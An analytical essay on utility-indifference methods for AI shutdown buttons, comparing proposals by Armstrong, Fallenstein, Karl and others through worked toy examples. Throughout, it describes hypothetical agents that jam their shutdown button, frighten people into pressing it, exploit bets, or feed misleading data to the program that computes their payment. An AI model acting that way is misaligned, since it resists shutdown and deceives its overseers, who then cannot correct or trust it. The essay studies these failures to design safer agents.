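Theorem 5 of the 2015 paper compares the agent's first choice to that of a U_N maximiser who believes the button won't go down. Someone who has just built a reliable arm to press the button on tails could hold that belief in two ways. She could discard the worlds where the button is pressed and conclude that the coin will land heads. Or she could still think heads and tails are equally likely and conclude that the arm will fail on tails. The compensated agent acts as if the coin will land heads, so the arm is worth 10 to it instead of 5.

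The difference remains if the arm can break. Suppose it jams on one tails toss in a hundred. The button then stays up whenever the coin lands heads (probability 50%) and when it lands tails but the arm jams (0.5%). Conditioning on an unpressed button makes heads about 99% likely, so the agent values the arm at about 9.9. With an intervention, the value is 5 however reliable the arm is, because setting the button directly provides no evidence about the toss.

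Carey and Everitt blur the distinction between conditioning and intervening. They define utility indifference with a conditional expectation, but one of their diagrams shows it as an intervention, alongside a later design by Taylor that does put interventions into the agent's objective. They say that both kinds of agent imagine their first action has no influence on the shutdown instruction. This is true of Taylor's design, but the compensated agent accounts for the arm's influence on the button when it works out which worlds to discard. If it ignored that influence, it would value the arm at 5.

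Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call one of their goals "effective disbelief", which means making an agent behave as if some event could never happen. They point out that an agent can behave this way and still have accurate beliefs. An agent convinced that a coin can't land heads will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin is fair but receives a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because its bets then affect its reward only on tails.

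Their formula for disbelief is conditioning, which removes the histories in which the event occurs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. But they apply it only to unriggable events, whose expected probability is the same whatever the agent does. This excludes the press in the original example, because the agent can make it more likely by building the arm.

The restriction doesn't remove the incentive in every case. Suppose the agent has to attach a button-pressing device to one of two fair coins, and U_N depends only on the first. The device presses the button if the chosen coin lands tails, so the probability of a press is 50% whichever coin the agent chooses. The press therefore meets the definition of an unriggable event, but the agent still values attaching the device to the first coin at 10 and to the second at 5, because its choice determines whether a press is evidence about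 the first coin.

Conditioning on the button staying up is also impossible if the agent builds a device that presses the button on both heads and tails, because there are no worlds with the button up to average over. An intervention still works, because the agent can replace the rule for the button with "button = up" even if the old rule would always have sent it down, and the value is 5 as before. When proving their guarantee for Taylor's design, Carey and Everitt can therefore drop the assumption that every instruction has some chance of occurring.

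If the device has a small chance of failure, the expectation is defined again but still isn't sensible. Suppose the device fails once in a million tosses. If the failures are unrelated to the coin, the agent values the device at 5. If the device fails only on tails, the value is 0, and if it fails only on heads, the value is 10. The button is almost certain to be pressed in all three cases, yet the agent's valuation depends entirely on the one toss in a million when it isn't. An agent that can choose when the device fails will choose heads, and will then shut itself down on practically every toss while expecting the full score of 10.

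## Tying the payment to a random event the agent cannot influence

The compensated agent builds the arm because it can choose which worlds have an unpressed button. Armstrong's original proposal avoids this by comparing the two outcomes of a random event that comes after the press and that the agent cannot influence, such as a quantum measurement that either passes or blocks the button's signal. Arbital credits Armstrong with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem but leaves out the random event, describing the payment as the most U_N the agent could expect minus the most U_S it could expect. The 2015 formula also leaves out the event, so it does not protect against the arm.

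Armstrong's 2010 report starts from a crude safety measure in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of rebellion. An AI that knows this will try to take control of the explosives or the person first. Armstrong wanted the AI to count being blown up as no worse than rebelling successfully. In an example he posted online, a rebellion that ignores the person has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives. Also taking control of the person raises that chance to 2%, because more can go wrong. An indifferent AI therefore prefers the first plan, which leaves the person free to set off the explosives.

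To give the explosion the same utility as a successful rebellion, the designers would need to know what utility the AI assigns to rebelling. If they knew that, they would set it to zero instead. Armstrong's correction is meant to work even if nobody understands the AI's utility function.

### Comparing only worlds with the same past

Let X = 1 mean that the random event lets the signal through, which has a fixed probability p close to 1, and let X = 0 mean that it blocks the signal. Take all the worlds in which the event happens, and group together those with the same history up to that moment. Each group E splits into E1, where X = 1, and E0, where X = 0. If u is the original utility function and U(E1) and U(E0) are its averages over the two halves, the new utility function v is

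```
v = u                      if X = 0, or if the event never happens
v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)      if X = 1
```

Subtracting U(E1) brings the average of the X = 1 half to zero, and adding U(E0) raises it to the average of the other half. The agent therefore expects the same score whether or not the signal gets through.

Armstrong first thought of using a single correction for all worlds, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two for each of two possible histories:

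| History | X | u | Single correction | Correction for each history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the single correction, the X = 0 worlds and the X = 1 worlds both average 1, so the agent starts out indifferent. But if it learns that it is in history A, a blocked signal is worth 2 to it and a successful one is worth 1. Using a separate correction for each history keeps the two values equal in each. The two halves of a group are identical until the event, so nothing the agent observes before then can rule out just one of them. Armstrong uses this to prove that the agent's earlier decisions don't depend on p.

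Grouping by history also makes the arm useless. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the random event then lets the signal through or blocks it. Every world with that history is a tails world, so U(E0) is 0 and the agent scores 0 on average. The agent can still decide which histories lead to a press, but it can't put heads worlds in one half of a group and tails worlds in the other.

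One reader of Armstrong's online post raised the lottery version of the exploit, in which the agent arranges to die if its ticket loses. Armstrong answered that the agent can only set off the detonator, and that the ticket has lost whether or not the explosives then work. The reader accepted this. But the objection does succeed against designs, such as the 2015 formula, that make the agent indifferent to the attempt to destroy it rather than to the random event that follows.

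### Why Armstrong wanted a quantum event

An agent may be unsure about an event only because it lacks information, and its estimate of p will change if it later learns more. Armstrong therefore preferred a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. His second choice was a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

A fixed p also makes the correction easier to calculate. The signal is equally likely to fail in every group, so if the agent merges two groups, the averages of the two halves still match. An agent that can't yet tell two histories apart can correct them as one and separate them later. People who have only a rough version of the agent's utility function can check that the averages match over any large set of worlds they can identify.

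His other reason was to ensure there are always blocked worlds to average over. If the agent worked out in advance that the signal was certain to get through, it would have to divide zero by zero to find U(E0). A quantum event with a real chance of blocking the signal prevents this.

Armstrong also saw practical difficulties. People probably couldn't sort all possible worlds into groups, so the AI would have to do it while also revising its picture of the world. He expected a self-improving agent to keep the correction, but warned that it might increase the utility of rebelling in worlds where the random event never happens, which the correction doesn't affect.

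*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extended the method from shutdown to any change of goals. When the agent receives a signal to switch utility functions, it loses the score it expects on the new function and gains the score it would have expected on the old one if the random event had permanently blocked the signal. Armstrong preferred this to making the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button, because false beliefs in a very intelligent system could have dangerous effects. But the agent has no reason to preserve the button, and may take it apart if it needs the materials.

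The correction adjusts the worlds where the signal gets through to match those where it fails, so the agent behaves as if the signal always failed. If the designers instead adjusted the worlds where it fails, the agent would behave as if every shutdown worked.

### Separating the press from the signal

In 2014, Fallenstein added the random event to the three-step model. The variable s is 1 if someone presses the button, and x is 1 if the random event lets the signal through. The agent switches from U_N to U_S only if both are 1:

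```
U = U_N                                    if s = 0 or x = 0
U = U_S − E[U_S | s = 1, x = 1; a1]
        + E[U_N | s = 1, x = 0; a1]        if s = 1 and x = 1
```

The bonus is now the average U_N over worlds where someone presses the button and the signal fails. To find the agent's expected score, take the three cases in turn:

```
no press:                  E[U | s = 0; a1]        = E[U_N | s = 0; a1]
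press, signal fails:       E[U | s = 1, x = 0; a1] = E[U_N | s = 1, x = 0; a1]
press, signal gets through: E[U | s = 1, x = 1; a1] = E[U_N | s = 1, x = 0; a1]
```

In the third case the two U_S terms cancel, as they did in the 2015 proof. The last two cases have the same value, so they combine:

```
E[U; a1] = P(s = 0; a1) × E[U_N | s = 0; a1]
         + P(s = 1; a1) × E[U_N | s = 1, x = 0; a1]
```

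The agent therefore plans with the right probability of a press but assumes that the signal will fail after every press. If a press has a probability of 50% and the random event blocks 1% of signals, the probabilities are:

| | True probability | Probability the agent plans with |
|---|---|---|
| No press | 50% | 50% |
| Press, signal fails | 0.5% | 50% |
| Press, signal gets through | 49.5% | 0% |

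The 2015 formula would move the weight of every press to the worlds without one, which is how it turns a fair coin into certain heads. Fallenstein's version moves it only between worlds that have a press. In the coin-and-arm example, the button stays up on heads, and U_N is 10. On tails the arm presses it, and U_N in the worlds where the signal fails is 0:

```
watch:  0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
arm:    0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
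```

The arm gains nothing, and if it costs anything to build, the agent won't build it.

This holds for other devices too. Suppose x is independent of everything else, and U_N depends only on facts that the signal doesn't affect, such as the coin. Then a blocked signal is no evidence about those facts, so E[U_N | s = 1, x = 0; a1] equals E[U_N | s = 1; a1]. The expected score becomes

```
E[U; a1] = P(s = 0; a1) × E[U_N | s = 0; a1]
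         + P(s = 1; a1) × E[U_N | s = 1; a1]
         = E[U_N; a1]
```

which is the true average of U_N. The agent that could wreck a warehouse on tails now values the plan at −45 and rejects it. The agent with a 10% chance of a 1,000-point windfall that would horrify its programmers expects 190 without altering them, so it no longer has a reason to change their minds about the windfall. Fallenstein could see no way to bring back the lottery machine under the independence assumption, but wasn't sure anyone could prove that none exists. The short derivation above rules it out only when the signal has no effect on U_N.

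### What happens if the agent can influence the signal

Now suppose the agent can influence x. It makes sure the button is pressed however the coin lands and arranges for the signal to fail only on heads. The coin then lands heads in every world with a press and a failed signal, so the agent expects 10 in those worlds. If the coin lands tails, the signal gets through and the agent shuts down and collects 10 in compensation, so it recovers everything it used to gain from the arm.

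Even a tiny influence on the signal can be valuable to the agent. Suppose the signal normally fails once in a million presses, and the agent can raise this to twice in a million when the coin lands heads. If the agent also ensures that the button is pressed, the probability of heads given a failed signal is two-thirds, and its expected score rises from 5 to 6.67. It would give up to 1.67 points to raise the failure rate on heads by one in a million.

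A fixed failure rate isn't enough to stop the agent from managing the news, just as an unriggable press isn't enough to protect the 2015 formula. Suppose the signal is blocked if a fair coin lands heads, and the agent can choose which of two coins to use. The signal fails half the time with either coin, but the agent will choose the one that U_N depends on. The event therefore has to be independent of everything the agent cares about, whatever the agent does. The designers also have to define x as the random event itself. If they define it as "the signal arrived", the agent can change x by cutting the wire.

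### A bet that loses everything

Even when the event is independent, the agent still acts on badly wrong odds about it. Fallenstein imagined a signal that fails with a probability of one in 10^100. The agent offers a bet to a businessperson who owns ten times as much as it does, and promises to make sure that someone presses its button. If the signal gets through, the agent will hand over all its assets. If the signal fails, the businessperson will hand over everything they own. The businessperson accepts, and the agent is practically certain to lose all it has.

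Suppose the agent owns 1, the businessperson owns 10, and U_N counts what the agent owns at the end. Once a press is certain, the agent considers only worlds where the signal fails, so it values the bet at +10, although the bet's true value is almost exactly −1. When the agent loses, the compensation makes up its score, but U_N is still 0.

The promise to have the button pressed is part of the scheme. In worlds without a press, the agent uses the correct odds for x and sees that the bet would cost it 1. If the two sides settle the bet whether or not there is a press, and P is the probability of a press, the agent values it at

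```
10 × P − 1 × (1 − P) = 11 × P − 1
```

The agent accepts the bet whenever the probability of a press is above 1/11, and it values the bet more as that probability rises. It therefore has a reason to cause a press, which violates the third requirement. The impossibility proof already showed that an indifferent agent must bet badly at least sometimes. Here the bad bets are about the signal instead of the coin, and someone who knows how the agent works can offer it as many of them as they like.

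### Planning for a shutdown that fails

The agent plans as if the signal will fail after every press, so it has to consider what people will do when they press the button and nothing happens. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, Armstrong himself calls this a "somewhat odd" world to plan for. People would try again to change the agent, look for another way to shut it down, and panic because something extremely unlikely had just happened. He would prefer an agent that is indifferent between people choosing one utility function and people choosing another, but his design makes it indifferent between an attempted change that succeeds and one that fails.

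The factory agent shows how much this can matter. If the agent just works, the chance that the button is pressed is 50%. Suppose that after a failed shutdown the programmers cut the power, which reduces output by 80 points. Jamming the button reduces the chance of a press to 10% and loses the agent 5 points, as before.

```
just work:       0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60
jam the button:  0.9 × 95  + 0.1 × 15 = 87
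```

The agent jams the button because a press leads to a power cut in every world it plans for. It is indifferent to whether the signal gets through, but not to the press itself. If the programmers instead assumed that the shutdown had worked and stopped interfering, and output rose by 20 points, alarming them into pressing the button would be worth 113, compared with 110 for working. So the agent is indifferent to the press only if a failed press leaves its prospects the same as no press.

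Taylor describes a related danger in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. If people might resort to bombs after the button fails, the agent has a reason to stop them, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. The designers could tell everyone not to use bombs then, but Taylor finds this brittle and unrealistic. In *The best value indifference method so far*, Armstrong agrees that this is the main problem with his setup. It treats a person's decision not to press the button as interchangeable with a random event that stops the button from working, although people react to the two very differently.

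The problem also weakens Armstrong's original example, where the AI rebels without trying to control the person with the detonator. Another reader pointed out that this person might have other ways to stop the AI, such as phoning the power plant. An AI that ignores only the explosives would still appear cooperative until it could survive everything else people might try. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference, though he thought the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, giving people more time.

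### How rare should the event be?

Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, proposed random events as a general way to define what would have happened otherwise. The designers choose an event X that the AI can't manipulate, such as a chaotic process or the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process, and make whatever they care about depend on it. For example, if an AI only answers questions, people might read its answer when X = 1, while the answer is erased unread when X = 0. "What would have happened if nobody had read it" is then what happens when X = 0. The designers can make X = 1 almost certain as long as X = 0 remains possible.

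Tying the payment to a random event X that the agent cannot influence avoids the difference between conditioning and intervention that makes the arm attractive. Because X is independent of the coin, heads and tails remain equally likely whether we condition on X = 0 or set X to 0 by intervention.

Soares objected that the method basically amounts to causal decision theory. In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, with two boxes instead of the game show's two doors, suppose the prediction is right when X = 1 but may be wrong when X = 0. An agent that conditions on X = 0 will take both boxes. Armstrong replied that he didn't mean an agent to use the method to work out the consequences of its own choices. He wanted to replace the button press with an event that is harder to hack. His reply answers the objection for the shutdown button, where the question is how to calculate the payment, and the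 problem with the arm affects a causal agent as much as an evidential one.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a more serious difficulty in his reply to the same post. Conditioning on an extremely unlikely event can lead an agent to strange conclusions, such as that the world isn't what it seems. Suppose the agent gives a one in a trillion chance to the hypothesis that it is in a simulation where half of all signals fail. If signals in the ordinary world fail once in 10^100 presses, a failed signal would make the agent practically certain that it is in the simulation. The bonus would then depend on how much U_N it expects to earn there. If ordinary signals fail once in a million presses, a failure raises the probability of the simulation to only about one in two million, which the agent can safely ignore. The failure rate therefore has to be well above the probability of any such hypothesis.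 Christiano warned that making the agent so confident in its model of the world that it rules out these hypotheses soon causes other problems.

He also doubted that anyone could say what people would do if a button that almost never fails did fail. They would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. He thought it better to condition on reasonably likely events, such as the human check that has a 1% chance of happening in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a robot at a concert.

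A more common failure would be easier to prepare for, but people would have to let the agent keep running after some genuine attempts to shut it down. If 1% of presses did nothing, the businessperson's bet would still be worth 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.89 after a press, but the agent would value it at +10.

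## Paying the agent by what is known when the button is pressed

Armstrong's random event makes the arm useless, but it leaves the agent with badly wrong odds about the event. A simpler repair, which doesn't need the event, is to make the compensation depend on what the agent has observed as well as on its first action. A commenter called Karl proposed this in October 2014, in reply to So8res's post about the corrigibility paper. In the 2015 formula, the compensation depends only on the first action, so the agent gets the same amount after tails as after any other press. Under Karl's proposal, an agent that has just seen tails can no longer expect any utility from U_N, so its compensation is 0.

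Armstrong and O'Rourke published the same idea for agents that take many steps, and a commenter arrived at it again in 2025. The payment removes the agent's reason to build the arm, but it can give the agent a new reason to keep people away from the button.

### A separate payment for each observation

Karl's formula, with b standing for any second action the agent could take, is

```
U = U_N                          if o is not in Press
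U = U_S + f(a1, o) − g(a1, o)    if o is in Press

f(a1, o) = max over b of U_N(a1, o, b)
g(a1, o) = max over b of U_S(a1, o, b)
```

(Karl's comment swaps the two cases, evidently by mistake.) The bonus f is the most the agent could still score on U_N if it ignored the button press. The penalty g is the most it can score on U_S.

Without a press, the agent picks the second action that is best for U_N and scores f. With a press, it picks the action that is best for U_S, which gives it g, and the payment turns that into g + f − g = f. The two cases have the same value, so the expected utility of a first action is

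```
E[U; a1] = sum over all o of P(o; a1) × f(a1, o)
```

The agent therefore plans with the right probability for every observation, including a press. Its only false assumption is about its own behaviour. As Karl put it, the agent chooses its first action as if it would go on maximising U_N after a press, whereas the 2015 agent chooses as if the button would never be pressed. After a press, the second action can't change f or g, so the agent shuts down.

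In the coin-and-arm example, suppose again that a clean shutdown is worth 3 on U_S. After tails, f is 0 and g is 3, so the payment is −3 and the agent ends up with a total of 0.

```
watch:  0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0           = 5
arm:    0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (3 + 0 − 3) = 5
```

The agent won't give up anything for the arm. The 0 is what the outcome after tails would have been worth if the button had not been pressed. The agent also rejects the plan to wreck a warehouse on tails, because the damage now counts in full, which makes the plan worth −45. In the factory, where nothing depends on a coin, the payment for just working is still 100 − 20 = 80.

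Karl's agent also values bets on the press correctly. The 2015 agent would accept the bet that risks a million paperclips to win one. If Karl's agent thinks a press is 50% likely, it values that bet at about −500,000 paperclips and turns it down. The businessperson who exploited Fallenstein's agent also has no bet to offer Karl's agent, because its formula contains no random event to bet on.

At first lackofcheese thought Karl's formula worked because it used the actual observation. Karl answered that the choice of second action in the bonus mattered more, and he had a point. If the designers replaced f and g with their averages over all the observations in Press, the agent's expected score would stay the same, and the arm would still be worth 5. But the bonus has to assume that the agent carries on after a press. Suppose a job is worth 10 if the agent finishes it and 4 if it shuts down halfway.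 A bonus based on what the agent really does after a press would be 4, and the agent would have a reason to prevent the press. Any average also has to leave out the observations without a press, because including them brings back the 2015 formula and its problem with the arm.

### Giving the agent a stake in shutting down well

U_S cancels out of Karl's formula, as it did in 2015, so the agent won't give up any U_N to make sure that the helpers it builds can be shut down. The fourth requirement is again not met.

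An early attempt by lackofcheese to fix this led the agent to maximise E[U_N | not Press; a1] + E[U_S | Press; a1]. Karl pointed out that such an agent would manage the news from both sides. It would cause a press after news that was bad for U_N and prevent one after news that was bad for U_S. With Karl's idea, lackofcheese then found a version without this flaw:

```
U = U_N + max over b of U_S(a1, o, b)    if o is not in Press
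U = U_S + max over b of U_N(a1, o, b)    if o is in Press
```

After any observation, the agent now scores the best available U_N plus the best available U_S, whether or not the observation counts as a press. Suppose that fitting a helper with a shutdown switch lowers U_N by 1 and raises the best available U_S from 0 to 3. Karl's agent would lose 1 and gain nothing by fitting the switch, so it leaves the switch out. This agent fits the switch because doing so raises its score by 2.

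The last version in the thread has a fixed weight p:

```
U = (1 − p) × U_N + p × max over b of U_S(a1, o, b)    if o is not in Press
U = p × U_S + (1 − p) × max over b of U_N(a1, o, b)    if o is in Press
```

The agent plans as if it will shut down with probability p, whatever it observes. It fits the switch if 3p > 1 − p, or p > 1/4. With p at 1/2, the agent makes the same choices as under the unweighted version. As p approaches 0, its first action becomes the one Karl's agent would choose. But p can't be exactly 0, because U_S would then drop out of the second line and the agent would have no reason to shut down after a press.

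The designers could get the same effect as the weight by rescaling U_S, since Soares noted that doubling U_S has the same effect as doubling the odds of a shutdown. He rewrote the formula so that it sets the button's state directly, and said that the method seemed to meet all the paper's requirements. But he wasn't very confident, and thought it "pretty likely" that the method still had hidden undesirable properties.

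One of these is a problem of scale, which lackofcheese raised. An agent might decide that it has to take over the world to save it, and build an army of helpers for the job. If leaving out their shutdown switches gains 1,000 on U_N and loses 3 on U_S, an agent that weights the two equally leaves them out. Multiplying U_S by 1,000 would reverse that decision, but then the agent would give up almost 3,000 points of U_N to put a switch on the most trivial helper. As a solution, lackofcheese suggested a U_S that penalises large failures more heavily than small ones. The difficulty then lies in writing U_S, which Soares agreed is really hard.

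### The corrective reward and a walk across London

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an agent that should maximise one reward, R, up to step t and a different one, R', afterwards. They give it R' for the whole run, plus a single corrective reward just after the switch:

```
C = V*(R, h) − V(R', π, h)
```

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, and V*(R, h) is the most R the agent could expect after that history. The second term, V(R', π, h), is the R' it expects if it follows its own policy, π. When R is U_N and R' is U_S, this is Karl's payment. In the three-step model, the history at the time of the payment is a1 and o, so V*(R, h) is f. After a press, the agent follows the best policy for U_S, so V(R', π, h) is g.

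Their Theorem 17 says that the agent acts optimally for R up to step t and optimally for R' after that. The second half is easy, because by then the agent already has its corrective reward and only R' is left to influence. For the first half, take any earlier history h and let h' be the history just after the switch:

```
expected total at h = V(R', π, h) + E[V*(R, h')] − E[V(R', π, h')]
                    = E[V*(R, h')]
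```

The agent's current expectation of R' equals the average of the expectations it will have just after the switch, so the first and last terms cancel. This leaves only the best achievable R, which the agent maximises.

They illustrate the theorem with a robot at a concert. Its job is to give wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, then serve drinks at the bar to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, and looks correctly indicate whether a guest is an adult two-thirds of the time. A human checks 1% of the robot's wristband decisions, and the robot loses 1 point for each mistake found. It gains 1 point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband. If the robot adds up all its points, it earns an average of about 0.50 per guest by judging looks and 0.99 by giving everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. With the corrective reward, the points from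 the bar no longer affect its choice at the door. It then loses an average of 1/300 of a point per guest by judging looks and 1/200 by giving everyone a wristband, so it judges by looks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the design isn't stable, since an agent that deleted C wouldn't gain or lose any expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of V(R', π, h), which leaves the agent with a small stake in R'. This is safe if the switch is certain to happen, but not if the button might not be pressed. If Karl's penalty cancelled only 99% of a U_S worth 3, every press would give the agent an extra 0.03, and so a slight reason to cause one. The weighted formula from the 2014 thread avoids this by adding the stake whether or not the button is pressed.

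A commenter under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 LessWrong post, illustrates the same idea with a story. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he gets there. Alice, elsewhere in London, has a radio transmitter with a button. If the button is pressed, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his reward changes to keep his expected earnings the same. Suppose the button is pressed at 11 pm, when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral. He expected £40 at the bridge and now expects £30 at the cathedral, so he gets an extra £10.

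Bob has no reason to touch the button, but he also doesn't prepare for a press. He wouldn't take a route that passed close to both places if it added even one minute to his walk to the bridge. With lackofcheese's weighted version, he would take that route for any p above 1/9 if it saved him 8 minutes on the way to the cathedral.

### Why choosing the moment of the press doesn't help

Theorem 17 covers a switch at a step fixed in advance, but an agent with an arm can choose when its button is pressed. It still can't profit by waiting for the right moment. To see why, suppose there are two coin tosses, and U_N is 5 for each heads. The agent first expects 5. After the first toss it expects 7.5 or 2.5, and after the second it has 10, 5 or 0.

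If the button is pressed when the first coin lands tails, the agent gets 2.5 for certain instead of an even chance of 5 or 0, which also averages 2.5. If it is pressed when the first coin lands heads, the agent gets 7.5 instead of an even chance of 10 or 5. Either way, the agent still expects 5 at the start, because a press only replaces a gamble with its average value. Under the 2015 formula, by contrast, a device that pressed the button after anything except two heads would be worth 10.

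The general argument uses the best U_N the agent can expect after each history:

```
M(t) = V*(U_N, history up to step t)
```

If the agent plays its best action for U_N, the average of M(t + 1) equals M(t), because the expectation at step t already accounts for everything that might happen at the next step. A worse action can only lower the average. M can rise or fall as news comes in, but it has no upward drift that the agent could exploit. The agent gets M(t) if the button is pressed at step t, and its final U_N, which is the last value of M, if the button is never pressed.

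No rule for when to stop such a process can raise its average, as long as the rule uses only what is known at the time and there is a deadline. This is the optional stopping theorem, a standard result in probability theory. The agent therefore can't expect more than M(0), which it gets by maximizing U_N.

The deadline matters because a gambler with unlimited time and credit, who bets £1 on one fair toss after another and stops as soon as he is £1 ahead, is certain to get there eventually. Armstrong and O'Rourke's agents run for a fixed number of steps, which rules this out. The values also have to be correct, because if the payment rests on mistaken or incomplete information, the agent can time a press to profit from the error.

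### When people react to the press

Optional stopping protects the designers from an agent that chooses its timing, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to how a press changes its prospects. Suppose an agent will score 10 on U_N if people leave it alone. After a press, people expect it to stop and would lock it out of its tools if it carried on, so it could score at most 2 on U_N. The bonus f is the most U_N the agent could get after the observation it has actually made, which includes the press. So f is 2, and an agent that obeys scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2.

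The agent would have scored 10 without the press, so it has a reason to prevent one. Suppose a press is 50% likely, and that jamming the button cuts the probability to 10% but lowers U_N by 1.

```
just work:       0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
jam the button:  0.9 × 9  + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2
```

The agent jams the button, even though just working is better by 1 whether or not the button is pressed. That violates the condition of weak indifference from the impossibility proof. Karl's formula gets bets on the press right because it counts the effect of the press on U_N, which also makes the agent care about the press. If people instead left the agent alone after a press because they assumed it had stopped, and it could then score 12, it would want to cause a press. This can happen without anyone ever locking the agent out, because the agent shuts down after a real press and the payment depends on a struggle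 that never takes place.

Taylor and Armstrong raised this problem for designs in which the shutdown signal fails and people then try something else. Karl didn't mention it, and neither did Armstrong and O'Rourke when they presented the corrective reward. In the 2014 thread, lackofcheese came closest, remarking that "indifference" was no longer the right word, since the agent isn't indifferent between observations with a press and those without, and "doesn't really need to be". On this view, the agent should be indifferent only to whether a given event counts as a press. If a red light means shutdown, for example, the agent has no reason to tamper with the list that defines what the light means.

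That is a real achievement, but the agent may still have a strong reason to stop anyone from turning on the light. The second of the five requirements is that the agent has no reason to prevent a press, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal corrigible only if it doesn't give an AI an incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Karl's agent fails both tests whenever a press would make people obstruct it.

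Bob lacks such a reason only because nobody in London reacts to the radio. Suppose Alice closes Tower Bridge whenever she presses her button, so that reaching it takes Bob 50 minutes instead of 20. At 11 pm, a press would cut his expected earnings from £40 to £10, so he would give up almost £30 to prevent a press that was otherwise certain.

Basing the payment on what the agent expected just before the press would help less than it seems to, because that expectation already allows for the chance of a press. In the example with the locked tools, an agent that just works expects 6 at that point. It would score 10 without a press and 6 with one, an average of 8. Jamming the button gives an average of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 8.92, so the agent still jams it. The change also brings back some of the original problem. If the agent learns about the coin and the press at the same moment, its expectation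 just before is 5, so it collects 5 on tails and the arm is worth 7.5 again.

To remove the incentive completely, the payment must equal the U_N the agent would have scored if the coin had landed the same way but the button had not been pressed. Karl's formula avoids calculating this counterfactual by using the observation the agent has actually made. This works when a press affects U_N only through the agent's own change of goal.

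### The dispute over whether a solution exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with two others, still treated the shutdown button as an unsolved problem in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page of the supplement, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, takes an imaginary computer scientist through a series of failed ideas. One is to rescale the two utility functions so that the agent expects the same utility from each. This works only until the next setback, when the agent expects less from its normal goal and wants the button pressed. The next idea, which the page leaves unnamed, amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI has a reason to terrify its users into pressing the button after every setback, so that the setbacks happen in worlds it considers impossible.

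This is a fair description of the 2015 formula, but it doesn't apply to Karl's. Under Karl's formula, a recent setback lowers the agent's bonus, so the agent gains nothing by frightening anyone. A footnote on the page describes the failure as one seen in "some clever ideas proposed". But the page doesn't describe a payment based on the agent's current prospects, and it reports that workshops with several mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, produced no really good idea.

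The commenter who told the story about Bob came up with the idea after reading this passage, then learned that it was very close to Armstrong's method with a known fix for managing the news. The commenter thinks the idea fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals at any moment without giving the AI an incentive to control the button. The commenter wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares still presented the problem as open, since Soares had taken part in the original discussion. By August 2026, no one, including Soares, had replied to the comment in the thread.

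The commenter is right about the arm and about the timing of a press, but wrong that the AI never has an incentive to control the button. People may react to a press, and their reaction can give the AI such an incentive. Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted more than an indifferent agent. They wanted an AI that would keep the switching code if it could edit itself and would put the same button on any robots it built. By contrast, Bob won't spend one minute preparing for a press, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's agent could delete its corrective reward at no loss. The supplement now says that the problem should have been called something like the "preference-learning problem". It describes the goal as an AI that could learn what people want without manipulating them into giving answers that are easy to satisfy.

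Koen Holtman, a systems architect who has written several papers on corrigibility, argued in online comments before the book came out that the technical problem was "mostly solved". He says the 2015 paper failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, and he points out that the paper proves only that one approach fails. In his view, Armstrong and O'Rourke have a correct design for a particular case, and his own later work extends indifference methods to repeated changes of goal. He thinks the big open problem is the policy question of how to make companies use these methods when doing so hurts their profits.

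*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents what Nayebi calls the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, a model in which an agent decides whether to let a person turn it off. His design ranks five utility functions, including ones for deference to people and access to the switch, and keeps the task reward bounded. It doesn't use a compensating payment. In the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one participant argued that evidence strong enough to support the book's pessimism would look like twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way and working out how to escape the resulting impossibility theorems. Nobody has written those papers, so the failed workshops are weak evidence that no solution exists.

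Holtman concedes that whether the problem is solved depends on what people mean by "corrigibility" and by "solved", and that a critic can always break a design by inventing an environment where it fails. This is a reasonable defence against far-fetched cases, but the case that causes trouble for Karl's payment, in which the agent jams its button, is realistic. People who press a shutdown button and then see the machine carry on will very probably try to stop it some other way.

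## Controlling what the payment calculation sees

Karl's payment makes the arm useless because it is based on everything the agent has observed. In practice, the calculation may use less information, for example if a separate program computes the payment from a log of the agent's activity. An agent that controls what goes into the log can then raise its own payment. This is observation manipulation, which also includes controlling who observes an event and how the system classifies it.

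### A calculator that hasn't seen the coin

Suppose a separate program, the calculator, sets the payment. It registers that the button has gone down but has no data on the coin, and it treats a press as unrelated to the toss. After any press, it estimates that the agent would have averaged 5 on U_N, and it brings the agent's total to 5. The agent can see the coin, so it presses the button on tails:

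```
watch:           0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
press on tails:  0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5
```

The payment works like a standing offer to buy the agent's prospects for 5. The agent sells them when they are worth 0 and keeps them when they are worth 10.

The agent can profit even without control over the button. Suppose the programmers are certain to press it after the coin toss. If a report of the toss reaches the calculator, the agent's total is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If no report arrives, the total is 5.

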